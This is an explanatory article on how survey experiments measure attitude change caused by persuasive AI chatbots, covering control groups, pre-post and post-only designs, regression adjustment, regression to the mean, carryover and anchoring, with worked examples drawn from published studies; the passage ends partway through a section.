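# Measuring attitude change in survey experiments on AI persuasion

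## How an experiment turns an AI conversation into a measured effect

A survey experiment on AI persuasion measures how far a conversation with an AI system moves people's opinions. Researchers recruit people online, have a chatbot argue for a policy with some of them, and compare the opinions they report afterward with those of a similar group that never heard the argument. The chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to write replies from very large amounts of text. The results also interest people outside universities, since a cheap chatbot that reliably changes minds would be useful to political campaigns and propagandists.

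Researchers define an attitude as a person's evaluation of an issue, policy or candidate. They cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from answers to survey questions. When a study reports that an AI moved people by ten points, part of that change may therefore come from how the researchers asked the questions rather than from the AI.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in 2025 and was the largest study of AI persuasion up to that year. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper reports three experiments with the same design, which is easiest to follow through one participant's experience.

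### One participant's path through the study

The participants are UK adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. New participants first write a few sentences about what they would change in the world, and a language model screens out incoherent answers. They then read in a consent form that the study may involve talking to an AI. After they answer some questions about their age, education and politics, the software picks a policy stance at random. Suppose the stance is that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to net zero by 2050, even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive.

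The participant now answers three questions about this stance, each on a scale from 0 to 100: whether they oppose or support the policy, how far they agree that it would be a bad idea, and how far they agree that it would have good consequences. The researchers reverse the "bad idea" answer so that 100 always means full agreement with the stance. Someone who answers 60, 30 and 65 scores 60, 70 and 65, for an average of 65.

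The next page shows the participant their score ("an overall preference of 65 out of 100") and asks them to explain in detail, in their own words, why they feel this way.

Another random draw then decides whether the AI will argue for the policy in its conversation with the participant. If so, the AI is told to persuade the participant to adopt the stance, or to agree more strongly if they already agree, without revealing that goal. Further random draws pick the language model and one of eight persuasion strategies, such as telling stories or supplying facts. The participant must stay for two turns to be paid and may continue for up to ten. The persuasive conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

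Participants answer the same three questions again as soon as the chat ends, and their new score is the outcome of the experiment. The screen then shows both scores side by side (for example, 65 before and 74 now) and asks for a written reason for the change. This request can't affect the outcome, which has already been measured, but the earlier request that participants defend their first score in writing could.

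### Why the change from before to after is not the effect

The participant's move from 65 to 74 does not by itself show that the AI caused the change. Some invented figures for two groups show why.

| Group | Mean score before | Mean score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI argues for the policy | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| AI chats about dogs | 50 | 53 | +3 |
| Difference between the groups | 0 | 9 | 9 |

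The persuasive conversation accounts for 9 of the 12 points in the top row. The people who talked about dogs moved by 3 points, even though their conversation didn't mention the policy. Perhaps writing out their reasons made them a little surer, or perhaps they answered carelessly the first time and thought harder the second. Whatever the cause, it affected the people in the top row too, so we subtract those 3 points from their 12.

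This subtraction works because of random assignment, which means that chance alone decides who gets which conversation. With enough people, the two groups are alike on average in party, age, stubbornness and everything else, including things the researchers didn't measure. The group that does not get the persuasion is the control group, and its second score is an estimate of how the persuaded group would have answered without the persuasion.

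The same idea can go into symbols. Every participant $i$ has two possible second scores, $Y_i(1)$ after a persuasive conversation and $Y_i(0)$ without one, and researchers only ever see one of the two. The average treatment effect is the mean gap between them over all $N$ people:

$$\text{ATE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\right]$$

Under random assignment, the difference between the two groups' mean second scores estimates the effect, which here is 62 − 53 = 9. This calculation doesn't use the "before" column. Hackenburg and colleagues also define their effect as a difference in second scores, and use the first scores only as an adjustment in the regression. Because people's initial attitudes vary widely, this adjustment narrows the margin of error around the estimate.

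An average treatment effect of 9 points could mean that everybody moved 9 points, or that one person in ten moved 90 and the rest didn't move. To judge whether an effect is large or small, researchers usually compare it with the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their mean (it is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean). An effect of 9 points is 0.3 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 30, but 0.6 if scores cluster more tightly and the standard deviation is 15. Researchers use this standardised figure to compare studies with different answer scales, but it depends on how much the people in the sample disagreed to begin with.

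Random assignment also keeps groups comparable only while people stay in the study. In the second experiment, 1.5% of the control group never gave a second score, compared with 4.9% of those assigned to GPT-4.5, then one of OpenAI's most capable models. If people quit because the chatbot annoyed them, those who remained would look more persuaded than the full group was. The researchers checked this by assuming that everyone who left had kept their first score. The estimate for GPT-4.5 fell from 11.4 points to 11.0, so dropout can explain very little of the effect.

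### What the control group does instead

Researchers have to decide what the control group does while the others hear the argument, and the choice changes what the estimate means.

The control group might go straight from the first round of questions to the second. Comparing against it removes the effects of answering twice, of writing the explanation, and of anything in the news that day. But the measured difference still includes the effects of having any conversation with the AI, since the treatment group has spent nine more minutes in the study, has got used to the AI, and may be more tired or in a better mood.

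Having the control group chat with an AI about an unrelated topic removes most of the differences between the groups other than the persuasion itself, because both now spend time talking to an AI. But only the treatment group spends that time thinking about net zero, and people can change their view of a policy just by thinking about it.

To remove this as well, the control group can have a neutral chat, in which the AI discusses the same policy without taking a side. But a balanced discussion still contains information, and information changes attitudes. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, a neutral chat about net zero raises support by 4 points and a persuasive one raises it by 9. A study whose control group did nothing would report the effect of the whole conversation, 9 points, while a study that used the neutral chat as its control would report only what the advocacy adds, 5 points.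 A reader who compares the two results may conclude that the AI systems differ when the only difference is in the control groups.

In their main text, Hackenburg and colleagues say only that their control group had no persuasive conversation. According to the supplement, most of these participants chatted with an AI about dogs, cats, office work, phones or books, but in the opening round of the first experiment about a fifth of them read a non-political text instead. In the follow-up by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. The effects in both studies therefore include any attitude change that comes from people thinking about an issue on their own for several minutes.

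### The size of the study and its main results

The three experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025 and covered 19 language models and 707 policy stances. For the first ten stances, the researchers picked policies with middling public support so that scores had room to rise or fall. The other 697 came from topics on the polling firm YouGov's website and from stances that GPT-4o wrote, and the researchers removed the awkward ones.

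Hackenburg and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 different people, counted by Prolific account, an average of 1.8 responses each. Their abstract originally gave 76,977 as the number of participants, which a correction in February 2026 addressed, and *How do AI models persuade?*, AISI's summary for general readers, has "over 76,000 participants". Many participants had therefore been through the procedure before. This does not invalidate the comparisons, since each experiment assigned people to groups afresh. But the debrief at the end tells people that the researchers wanted to see whether AI could persuade them, so anyone who finished one experiment and returned for another had already read what it was about.

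The researchers give their effects in "percentage points", and in the July 2025 preprint Hackenburg and colleagues even called the answer scale "a percentage point scale". Strictly, percentage points measure a change in a share of people, as when support for a party rises from 40% to 45% of voters. These effects are points on a 0–100 answer scale, and the average shift on that scale doesn't show how many people changed sides. If ten people all move from 30 to 40, the mean rises by 10 points but nobody crosses the midpoint. If they all move from 45 to 55, the mean rises by the same amount and all ten change sides. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues do report one result as a share of people. Of those who at first opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to various groups of human persuaders.

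The most persuasive off-the-shelf model was the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which raised agreement by 11.8 scale points over the control group. The August 2024 version raised it by 8.6 points in the same experiment. A very small model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, raised it by 1.2 points, an effect not reliably distinguishable from zero. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted people by 6.1 points, and having a conversation with it shifted them by about 3 points more than the message did. After a month, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

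Most of the article is about what makes a model more persuasive, and there the differences are smaller:

- Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6. (The abstract gives this as 27%, which is the ratio of one effect to the other and not a share of people either.)
- Ten times as much computing power in training went with a gain of 1.6.
- Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added 0.4.

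Combining the most effective model, instructions and training brought the effect to 15.9, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed with the stance at the start. Some of that training used the changes that earlier participants had reported. The follow-up study compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters moved people by 8.3 more than the control group, and the AI models' effect was 4.6 larger than the debaters'.

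These effects are large for a few minutes of text, and random assignment makes it hard to attribute them to chance differences between the groups. But random assignment doesn't show whether people's attitudes changed along with their answers. Several of the findings also rest on differences of one to three points, so even a modest measurement distortion could matter if it affected some groups more than others.

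Such a distortion can enter the procedure at four places. The first is the initial round of questions, because a participant who has answered 65, seen that number repeated on the screen and defended it in writing may be reluctant to change it, or may listen differently to what comes next. The second is the scale, which asks people to express a view of net zero as a number between 0 and 100 and to agree or disagree with ready-made statements. The third is the participant's guess about the study's purpose, because someone who has just heard an AI argue hard for a policy and then sees the same three questions again can work out what the researchers are looking for. The fourth is the timing of the second round of questions, which comes moments after the conversation, while the arguments are fresh and nobody has had a chance to rebut them.

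## Asking before and after, or only after: what each design estimates

In a post-only design, researchers might, for example, randomly assign some participants to hear an AI argue for net zero, then ask everyone's opinion once, at the end. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes this design as still the default in political science. In a pre-post design, researchers also ask both groups the same question at the start. If answering the first question has no effect on people's opinions, the two designs estimate the same average treatment effect, and the main reason to ask twice is to narrow the margin of error.

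### Three ways to calculate the effect

Call a person's first answer $X$ and their second answer $Y$. A bar over a letter means a group average, with $T$ for the people the AI tried to persuade and $C$ for the control group. The plainest estimate uses only the second answers:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{post}}=\bar Y_T-\bar Y_C$$

Researchers who asked twice can instead compare how far each group moved:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{change}}=(\bar Y_T-\bar X_T)-(\bar Y_C-\bar X_C)$$

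Or they can fit a regression that predicts each person's second answer from their first answer and their group, where $T_i$ is 1 for someone in the persuasion group and 0 for someone in the control group:

$$Y_i=a+bX_i+\tau T_i+e_i$$

Here $\tau$ is the effect, $b$ measures how strongly the first answer predicts the second, and $e_i$ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. Medical statisticians call this analysis of covariance, or ANCOVA. Hackenburg and colleagues adjust for first answers this way.

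The three methods are more closely related than they look. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, move $bX_i$ to the left-hand side of the regression, which turns it into a comparison of $Y-bX$ between the groups. This is a comparison of change scores when $b$ is 1 and the post-only difference when $b$ is 0. The regression estimates $b$ from the data, and in practice the estimate is rarely exactly 1.

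In a large study the choice makes little difference to the estimate itself, because the groups start out nearly level, but in a small study they may start further apart. Suppose the AI has no effect, but by chance the persuasion group starts at 46 and the control group at 50, and each point of difference in first answers predicts 0.8 of a point in second answers. The expected second scores are then 46.8 and 50. The post-only difference is −3.2, as if the AI had backfired. The change scores give +0.8, as if it had worked a little. The regression subtracts 0.8 times the starting gap and gives the correct answer, zero. For this reason, Clifton and Clifton recommend always adjusting for the first score by regression, even when researchers want to report their results as changes.

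### How much precision the first answer buys

Suppose the first and second answers have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them (1 if the first answer predicts the second perfectly, 0 if it says nothing about it). Then

$$\text{Var}(Y-bX)=\sigma^2(1+b^2-2b\rho)$$

With $b=0$, the variance is $\sigma^2$, the post-only case. With $b=1$, it is $2(1-\rho)\sigma^2$, the change score. The variance is smallest at $b=\rho$, where it equals $(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2$, and the regression achieves this minimum.

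The number of participants a study needs is proportional to this variance. With half the people in each group, an effect of $d$ standard deviations requires a total of about

$$N=\frac{4(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}\times\text{relative variance}$$

where 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect, which statisticians call 80% power. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give the same formulas per group. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, or 6 points on a 0–100 scale if the standard deviation is 30, the totals are:

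| Correlation between the two answers | Post-only | Change scores | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 784 | 1,098 | 713 |
| 0.5 | 784 | 784 | 588 |
| 0.7 | 784 | 470 | 400 |
| 0.8 | 784 | 314 | 282 |
| 0.9 | 784 | 157 | 149 |

At a correlation of 0.9, asking before and after gives the same precision as asking only afterward with five times as many people. At a correlation of 0.3 (top row), researchers who use change scores need 40% more people than if they had ignored the first answers. Every answer contains some noise, such as a careless drag of the slider. Subtracting the first answer removes the stable differences between people but adds that answer's noise, and below a correlation of 0.5 the added noise outweighs the gain. The regression avoids this because it subtracts only as much of the first answer as improves precision, so in a study of reasonable size it does no worse than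 either of the other methods.

Walters and colleagues calculated 464 correlations between first and later answers in 20 health trials. The mean was 0.50, and most were between 0.4 and 0.6, with lower values at longer intervals. The later answers came between a week and two years after the first. In an AI persuasion experiment the two answers are usually minutes apart, so I expect the correlation to be considerably higher, although some of it may come from people remembering their first answer.

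The number of questions also affects the required sample size. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) reports that in a door-to-door canvassing experiment on abortion attitudes, single questions correlated at about 0.5 between surveys, while an average of several questions correlated at about 0.9. By the formula above, asking one question beforehand reduces the required sample to 75% of what a post-only design needs, and asking a multi-question index reduces it to 19%. For this reason alone, it makes sense that Hackenburg and colleagues used three questions per stance.

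These reductions in sample size matter most for comparisons between AI systems, where the differences are small. To detect a 2-point gap between two models on a scale with a standard deviation of 30, a post-only study would need about 7,060 people for that one comparison. A study that also asked beforehand, and used regression to adjust for the first answer, would need about 1,340 if the two answers had a correlation of 0.9.

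### Regression to the mean

Selecting participants by their first answers can distort estimates of attitude change. People who give a very high first answer include some whose opinion is that strong and some who happened to overstate theirs. Those who overstated their opinion have no particular reason to do so again, so the average falls when the question is repeated, even if nobody has changed their mind. This is regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed in the nineteenth century that tall parents have children shorter than themselves on average, and short parents have taller ones.

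Suppose the average belief in some claim is 50 out of 100, and researchers recruit only strong believers, whose first answers average 80. Suppose also that the question's reliability is 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation in answers reflects stable differences between people and the rest is noise. With no treatment at all, the expected second answer is

$$50+0.8\times(80-50)=74$$

If these people talk to a chatbot and then average 60, their belief has fallen by 20 points, but it would have fallen by 6 without the chatbot. A control group recruited by the same rule falls to 74, so the 14-point difference between the groups is the effect of the chatbot on people like these. Without a control group, researchers could not tell how much of the 20-point fall the chatbot caused.

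The best-known AI experiment of this kind is by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 Turbo condensed it into one sentence. Participants rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers excluded anyone who rated it below 50. The rest had three rounds of conversation with the AI. It argued against the theory with 60% of them, and with the others it discussed the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. Then everyone rated the sentence again.

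In the first study, the persuasive conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation, after adjusting for the first rating. Belief fell by 21.43% in the persuasion group and by 1.04% in the control group. In the second study, the effect was 12.3 points, and belief fell by 19.41% in the persuasion group and by 2.94% in the control group. The abstract's "~20%" is close to the raw fall in the persuasion group, and subtracting the control group's fall would lower it slightly.

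The control groups fell much less than the 6 points in the invented case because answers regress toward the average of the group from which the researchers selected people, and here that average was already high. People in this group were rating a theory they had just named as one they believed, so the cutoff at 50 removed few of them. The first study removed 56 people and kept 774, and the second removed 209 and kept 1,553. The second study removed a larger share and its control group fell further, as regression to the mean would predict, but two studies are too few to make much of this.

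Another result from the first study shows the effect more clearly. Participants also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. In the control group, where nobody argued with participants about any conspiracy theory, average belief in these theories rose by 1.64 points. But when Costello and colleagues looked only at the theories each person had initially rated above 50, belief in the same group fell by 3.32 points. Selecting theories by their first rating therefore reversed the direction of the change. In the persuasion group, belief in the initially endorsed theories fell by 9.39 points, so the control group's drop was about a third as large, even without persuasion.

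A fall in a control group can have other causes. People in the control groups of alcohol trials often report drinking less at follow-up, and some researchers suspected that being asked about their drinking had made them cut down. In *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014) tested whether regression to the mean could instead explain the fall, using 967 people in a New Zealand study who answered twice, six months apart. Those with higher first scores tended to show larger falls, as regression to the mean predicts.

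Regression to the mean also affects results reported as shares of people, such as the share of initial opponents whom the AI won over in the follow-up study with elite debaters. The researchers identified opponents by their first answers, and some would have crossed the midpoint when asked again even without any persuasion. The comparison with human persuaders is safer because the researchers selected opponents the same way in every group.

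### Other uses of the first answer

Researchers also use the first answer to choose which side the AI takes. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, did this in the second of their two experiments, where the AI always argued against the participant's initial view. Participants in this design have room to move toward the AI's position, so the effect is not directly comparable with one from a study where many participants already agreed with the AI. The design also complicates comparisons between arguing for a policy and arguing against it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support by 26.2 percentage points when it argued for a policy and lowered it by 11.8 when it argued against. As Chen and colleagues point out, this difference could come from the arguments or from the people, because the first group were initially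 opponents and the second were supporters.

Asking before treatment also lets the AI use the participant's answer. Costello and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo each participant's first rating and written reasons so that it could respond to that person's particular views. A post-only study could still give the AI the reasons, but not the rating.

A change between someone's first and second answers doesn't establish that the AI persuaded them, because answers also vary through noise. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six AI models or, in the control condition, chatted about travel. Among those who discussed policy, answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for questions about US politics and 1.30 points for questions about AI chatbots. These averages ignore direction, so moves up and down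 don't cancel. They therefore capture the effects of conversations that push people in different directions, but noise also adds to them. If answers have a standard deviation of 3 and the correlation between first and second answers is 0.9, people whose opinions haven't changed will still give second answers that differ from their first by about 1.1 points on average. The control group is needed to estimate how much of the movement is noise.

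This matters for Hewitt and colleagues' results on polarisation. Answers became more spread out after the policy conversations, and the increase was statistically significant, but the difference from the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

Chen and colleagues also used individual changes to look for persuasive tactics. They had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten tactics and related the ratings to how far each participant moved. Participants tended to move more when the AI suggested concrete actions, such as calling a state representative, and less when it argued combatively. The tactics may not have caused these differences. An AI may suggest calling a politician only once the participant has started to agree, and Chen and colleagues warn that the tactics may depend on how receptive the person was.

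Finally, first answers help researchers check who dropped out. Costello and colleagues contacted their participants again after ten days, and about 16% of each group did not respond. The equal rates are reassuring, but the missing people could still have been the firmest believers. Within the persuasion group, the researchers found no significant difference in first ratings between those who came back and those who didn't. They also recalculated the effect assuming that everyone missing had returned to their first rating, and it was still 12.7 points. Researchers running a post-only study can count dropouts but can't do either check, because they have no first ratings.

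### Measuring the outcome only afterward

Chen and colleagues' main results look like those of a post-only study. They measure attitudes once, after the conversation, on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and report the difference between the persuasion and control groups. Their first experiment, in August 2025, randomly assigned 12,988 people to one of two issues: raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, or letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state tuition at state colleges. The control group watched an unrelated 30-second video, though a technical fault meant that some people assigned to the minimum-wage issue saw a blank page instead. On tuition, talking to an AI raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video.

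But participants had answered questions on both policies before the experiment began, and the researchers list those answers among their background variables. By the definitions used here, the design is pre-post, even though the outcome is a later answer and not a change in answers. The background variables also include views on guns, abortion and affirmative action, party, ideology, presidential vote, age, sex and race.

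In a true post-only study, researchers can still adjust for these other variables if they measure them before the conversation. The relative variance is then $1-R^2$, where $R^2$ is the share of variation in the outcome that all the background variables together predict. If party, ideology and views on related issues predict 40% of the variation, the study in the earlier example needs 470 people instead of 784. This matches a change score at a correlation of 0.7, without asking anyone the outcome question in advance. Poor predictors barely reduce the required sample. Broockman and colleagues cite a study in which commercial data and public records predicted only 0.5% of the variation in people's presidential vote choice, which would lower the 784 by four.

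By a rough calculation, adjusting for the background questions improved the precision of Chen and colleagues' estimate roughly as much as doubling the sample would have. At most 6,114 people were in the AI and control groups for the tuition question. If opinion was about evenly split, the standard error of an unadjusted difference would be at least 1.3 percentage points, and Chen and colleagues report 0.9. The reported figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the earlier tuition question and how much from the others.

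The fault with the minimum-wage video left the first experiment without a human benchmark on that issue, so the researchers took one from an earlier study, in which a campaign video had moved opinion by 9.7 points. The two samples differed somewhat in politics and demographics, so the researchers also used participants' background answers to reweight the earlier sample to resemble the new one. This lowered the video's estimated effect to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the AI. The AI was ahead with or without the adjustment, but reweighting roughly doubled its lead, from 3.9 to 7.7 points.

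### When each person gets both conditions

Unlike a pre-post design, a within-subject design puts each participant through both the treatment and the control condition, in random order, and asks for an answer after each. Researchers then pool the two periods by averaging the treatment–control difference from each. Liu and Zhang reanalyse an experiment on whether Americans are more supportive of spending described as "assistance to the poor" than of spending described as "welfare". Pooling cut the standard error from 0.070 to 0.033, a reduction that would otherwise take more than four times as many participants.

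But the first condition may still be affecting people when they reach the second. Suppose everyone has two chats, one in which an AI argues for net zero and one about dogs, and reports their support for net zero after each. Support starts at 50, the persuasive chat adds 9 points, and 6 of those points remain after a later chat about dogs.

| Order of the chats | Support after the first chat | Support after the second chat |
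|---|---|---|
| Net zero, then dogs | 59 | 56 |
| Dogs, then net zero | 50 | 59 |
| Persuaded minus control | 9 | 3 |

The first period gives the correct estimate, 9. The second gives 3, because the people who have just talked about dogs retain most of the effect of the earlier persuasion. Pooling the two periods gives 6.

Liu and Zhang derive the general rule. Let $\tau$ be the average treatment effect, and let $\delta$ be the carryover gap, meaning the average carryover from the control condition minus the average carryover from the treatment. Then the first period estimates $\tau$, the second estimates $\tau+\delta$, and the pooled estimate is centred on

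$$\frac{\tau+(\tau+\delta)}{2}=\tau+\frac{\delta}{2}$$

In the example, $\delta$ is 0 − 6 = −6, so the pooled estimate is off by −3. Carryover does not bias this estimate if it is equal in both orders. If a first chat on any topic makes people 2 points more agreeable in the second period, those 2 points cancel.

Carryover is unlikely to be equal in AI persuasion experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that more than a third of the effect remained after a month, so nearly all of it should remain after a few minutes. If the whole effect remained, the groups would not differ in the second period, and pooling the two periods would halve the estimate. Using a different policy in each chat would avoid most of the carryover, though people might still carry over their trust in the AI or their suspicions about the study.

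Liu and Zhang show why it is unreliable to test for a carryover gap and pool the two periods only if the test finds none, using the first period alone otherwise. The test compares two estimated effects, each with its own noise, so it is usually less sensitive than the test for the treatment effect. In the welfare experiment, with 453 respondents and a three-point scale, the researchers could detect a treatment effect of 0.20 with 80% power from the first period alone, but the smallest carryover gap they could detect with the same power was 0.34. When Liu and Zhang altered the data by subtracting 0.20 from the second answers of everyone who had seen the "welfare" wording first, the test still detected no gap. A study large enough for a reliable carryover test will generally be large enough to use the first period alone.

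Choosing the estimate based on the test also makes the reported uncertainty too small. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect in 95% of repeated studies. In calculations based on the welfare experiment, intervals from the test-then-pool procedure contained it in 92.4% of studies when there was no carryover gap, and in as little as 43.3% when the gap was 0.19. Adding participants can initially reduce this coverage further, because the pooled interval narrows around the wrong value. Coverage recovers only when the sample is so large that the test almost always detects the gap, which leads researchers to use the first period alone.

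Liu and Zhang suggest that researchers argue from the substance of the study that the gap is small, and report how large it would have to be to overturn the result. If $t$ is the pooled estimate divided by its standard error, the gap needed to remove statistical significance is

$$2\left(1-\frac{1.96}{|t|}\right)$$

times the pooled estimate. With $t=6$, it would have to be 1.35 times as large as the estimate itself. In eight papers with usable data, the estimated gap averaged 0.35 times the pooled estimate, while the gap needed to overturn significance averaged 1.17 times. Most of those studies can therefore be trusted on whether there is an effect and in which direction. The size is less secure. A gap of 0.35 shifts the estimate by about 18%, or nearly 2 points on a 10-point effect, which is as large as many of the differences between AI models.

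A pre-post experiment avoids this problem because everyone answers the question before being randomly assigned to a group. Any average effect of answering is then present in both groups and cancels out when they are compared, provided that answering doesn't also change how people respond to the persuasion.

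## How a first answer can change the second

If answering questions about net zero raises everyone's support by 2 points, comparing the persuasion group with the control group cancels out the increase. But if people become reluctant to move away from a number they have given, the estimated effect will be too small. Their reluctance reduces the shift in the persuasion group but has little effect in the control group, where nobody has argued for the policy.

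The extra 2 points are a main effect of answering beforehand, whereas the reluctance produces an interaction because it changes the effect of the conversation. Campbell and Stanley (1963) explain in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* that a control group can't remove an interaction. Researchers then have a correct estimate for people who have just stated their opinion, but no sure estimate for anyone else. Campbell and Stanley worry less about this in schools, where pupils take tests all the time, than in research on mass communication, where attitude questionnaires are unusual. Chatbots are closer to mass communication in this respect, since few people rate a policy from 0 to 100 before discussing it with a chatbot.

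### How people arrive at an answer

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering a survey question into four steps. People work out what the question is about, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, combine these into a judgement, and choose a response. At the last step they fit the judgement to the scale and may edit it, for example to match something they said earlier. An earlier question can affect any of these steps. It can affect retrieval, for example, because people rarely retrieve everything they believe about an issue, and whatever they thought about recently comes to mind most easily.

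In one American survey, about half of respondents said the United States should admit newspaper reporters from Communist countries. The figure rose to nearly three quarters among people who had first answered a question about whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters, probably because that question had made them think about fairness. Most of the research that Tourangeau and Rasinski review likewise uses two different questions in one questionnaire. A pre-post design repeats the same question, so applying their findings to it requires an extra inference.

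### Anchoring on a remembered number

Few people have an opinion on net zero that is precise to one point in a hundred. A participant who remembers answering 65 can start from that number and adjust it, and may adjust too little. Suppose the second answer $Y$ is a weighted average of the person's present attitude $A$ and their first answer $X$:

$$Y=(1-w)A+wX$$

A conversation that changes attitudes by $\tau$ therefore changes answers by only $(1-w)\tau$. With $w=0.2$, a 10-point effect is measured as 8 points. In the control group, if attitudes haven't changed, $A$ and $X$ are equal on average and the anchor doesn't affect the mean.

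If $w$ is the same throughout a study, every effect shrinks in proportion. With a $w$ of 0.2, a 2-point gap between two AI models becomes 1.6 points, and the models keep the same ranking. Rankings can change if $w$ differs between conditions. Someone who reads a 200-word message answers again after a minute or two, while someone who has a nine-minute conversation has longer to forget their first answer. If both moved attitudes by 10 points, but $w$ were 0.3 after the message and 0.1 after the conversation, the message would seem to move people by 7 points and the conversation by 9. Anchoring could therefore account for part of the 3-point advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found for conversations, if people forget their first answers that quickly.

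Reference points don't always attract later answers. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe an experiment in which people who had recalled happy events rated their present lives lower than people who had recalled unhappy ones. A person's own earlier answer to the same question seems more likely to attract the later one, but only if they remember it. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) mentions an earlier experiment with 965 students in which many whose answers had changed said their opinions had not. People who clearly remembered their first answer would have noticed the change, though some of these students may not have been paying attention. Participants in the Hackenburg experiments had less need to remember their answers, because the software showed them their average score.

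### Consistency pressure, private and public

Isenberg and Brauer (2022) define consistency as people acting in line with their beliefs, earlier statements, self-concept (how they see themselves) and self-presentation (how they want others to see them). Self-concept and self-presentation can each keep a second answer close to the first, but the attitude behind the answer will differ between the two cases.

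Someone who has just opposed net zero and then hears a good argument for it may feel cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting views. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, describe how this discomfort may lead people to reject an argument or interpret it in a way that leaves their opinion intact. This private pressure makes the attitude itself change less. Public pressure instead leads someone the argument has persuaded to repeat their old answer to avoid looking fickle. *The gentle science of persuasion, part four* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2007), an article on the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, emphasises this concern for reputation.

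Both pressures shrink the estimated effect. If the pressure is only public, people have changed their minds more than they report, and the rest of the effect should appear when the same people answer somewhere they don't connect with the experiment. Private pressure leaves no such hidden change. Public pressure should be weaker in an online survey than in a face-to-face interview, though online participants still know that researchers will read their answers.

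People also differ in how much they value being consistent, a trait psychologists call preference for consistency. *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* (Guadagno, Asher and colleagues, 2001) examined this trait using the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a small request is followed by a larger one. A strong preference for consistency can make the technique more effective. Reminding people of their earlier behaviour made some of them more consistent and others less so. The study tested responses to requests rather than changes in opinion, but the same trait could be used to test the theory in AI experiments. If consistency pressure is at work, answering beforehand should reduce the measured effect most among people who score high on the trait.

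Tourangeau and Rasinski expect the pressure to answer consistently to be greatest when people care about the issue and can easily see that two questions are related. The relation is easiest to see when the same question is asked twice. People who care less may be more concerned with appearing moderate, which could move their answers toward the middle of the scale.

### Sensitisation in both directions

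Pretest sensitisation occurs when answering a first question changes how a person takes in the treatment. Campbell and Stanley illustrate it with a Hollywood film against antisemitism. Some viewers might enjoy the love story without noticing the message, but they would probably notice it if they had just filled in a 100-item questionnaire on antisemitism. Researchers who gave everyone the questionnaire first would overestimate the film's effect on ordinary audiences.

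Answering can also make people less receptive. It brings their existing reasons to mind, so they may start the conversation with counterarguments ready. *Unfreezing attitudes*, a conference abstract, bases another explanation on a mathematical model of opinion formation by van der Maas and colleagues. In this model, new information gradually shifts the opinions of people who are not very involved in an issue, while highly involved people hold one position firmly and need more information to leave it. If answering a questionnaire makes people more involved, it may "freeze" their attitudes just before researchers try to change them. The abstract proposes an experiment and reports no results.

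Most of the early studies that Campbell and Stanley cite found no interaction between a first test and the treatment, and none found that a first test made people more receptive. In an experiment by the psychologist Richard Solomon, taking a test first made spelling lessons less effective, and other research suggested that answering questions first made films less persuasive.

The content of the first questions may matter too. *Pretesting as determinant of attitude change in evaluation research* (1979) reports that a questionnaire made up mostly of negative statements about a teaching method distorted students' later answers. In *The reactive effect of pretesting in attitude change research* (1980), an experiment with 203 undergraduates, positive statements beforehand counteracted the development of negative feelings. The effect was small in the earlier research and even smaller in this experiment,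 where it appeared only when the two questionnaires were identical. Hackenburg and colleagues' questions include one statement on each side (a bad idea, good consequences), which should limit this kind of bias.

In AI experiments, giving a first answer seems more likely to lower participants' receptiveness than to raise it. A first question might alert film viewers to a message they would otherwise miss, but people who discuss net zero with a chatbot for seven turns will notice the topic anyway.

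### The invitation to revise

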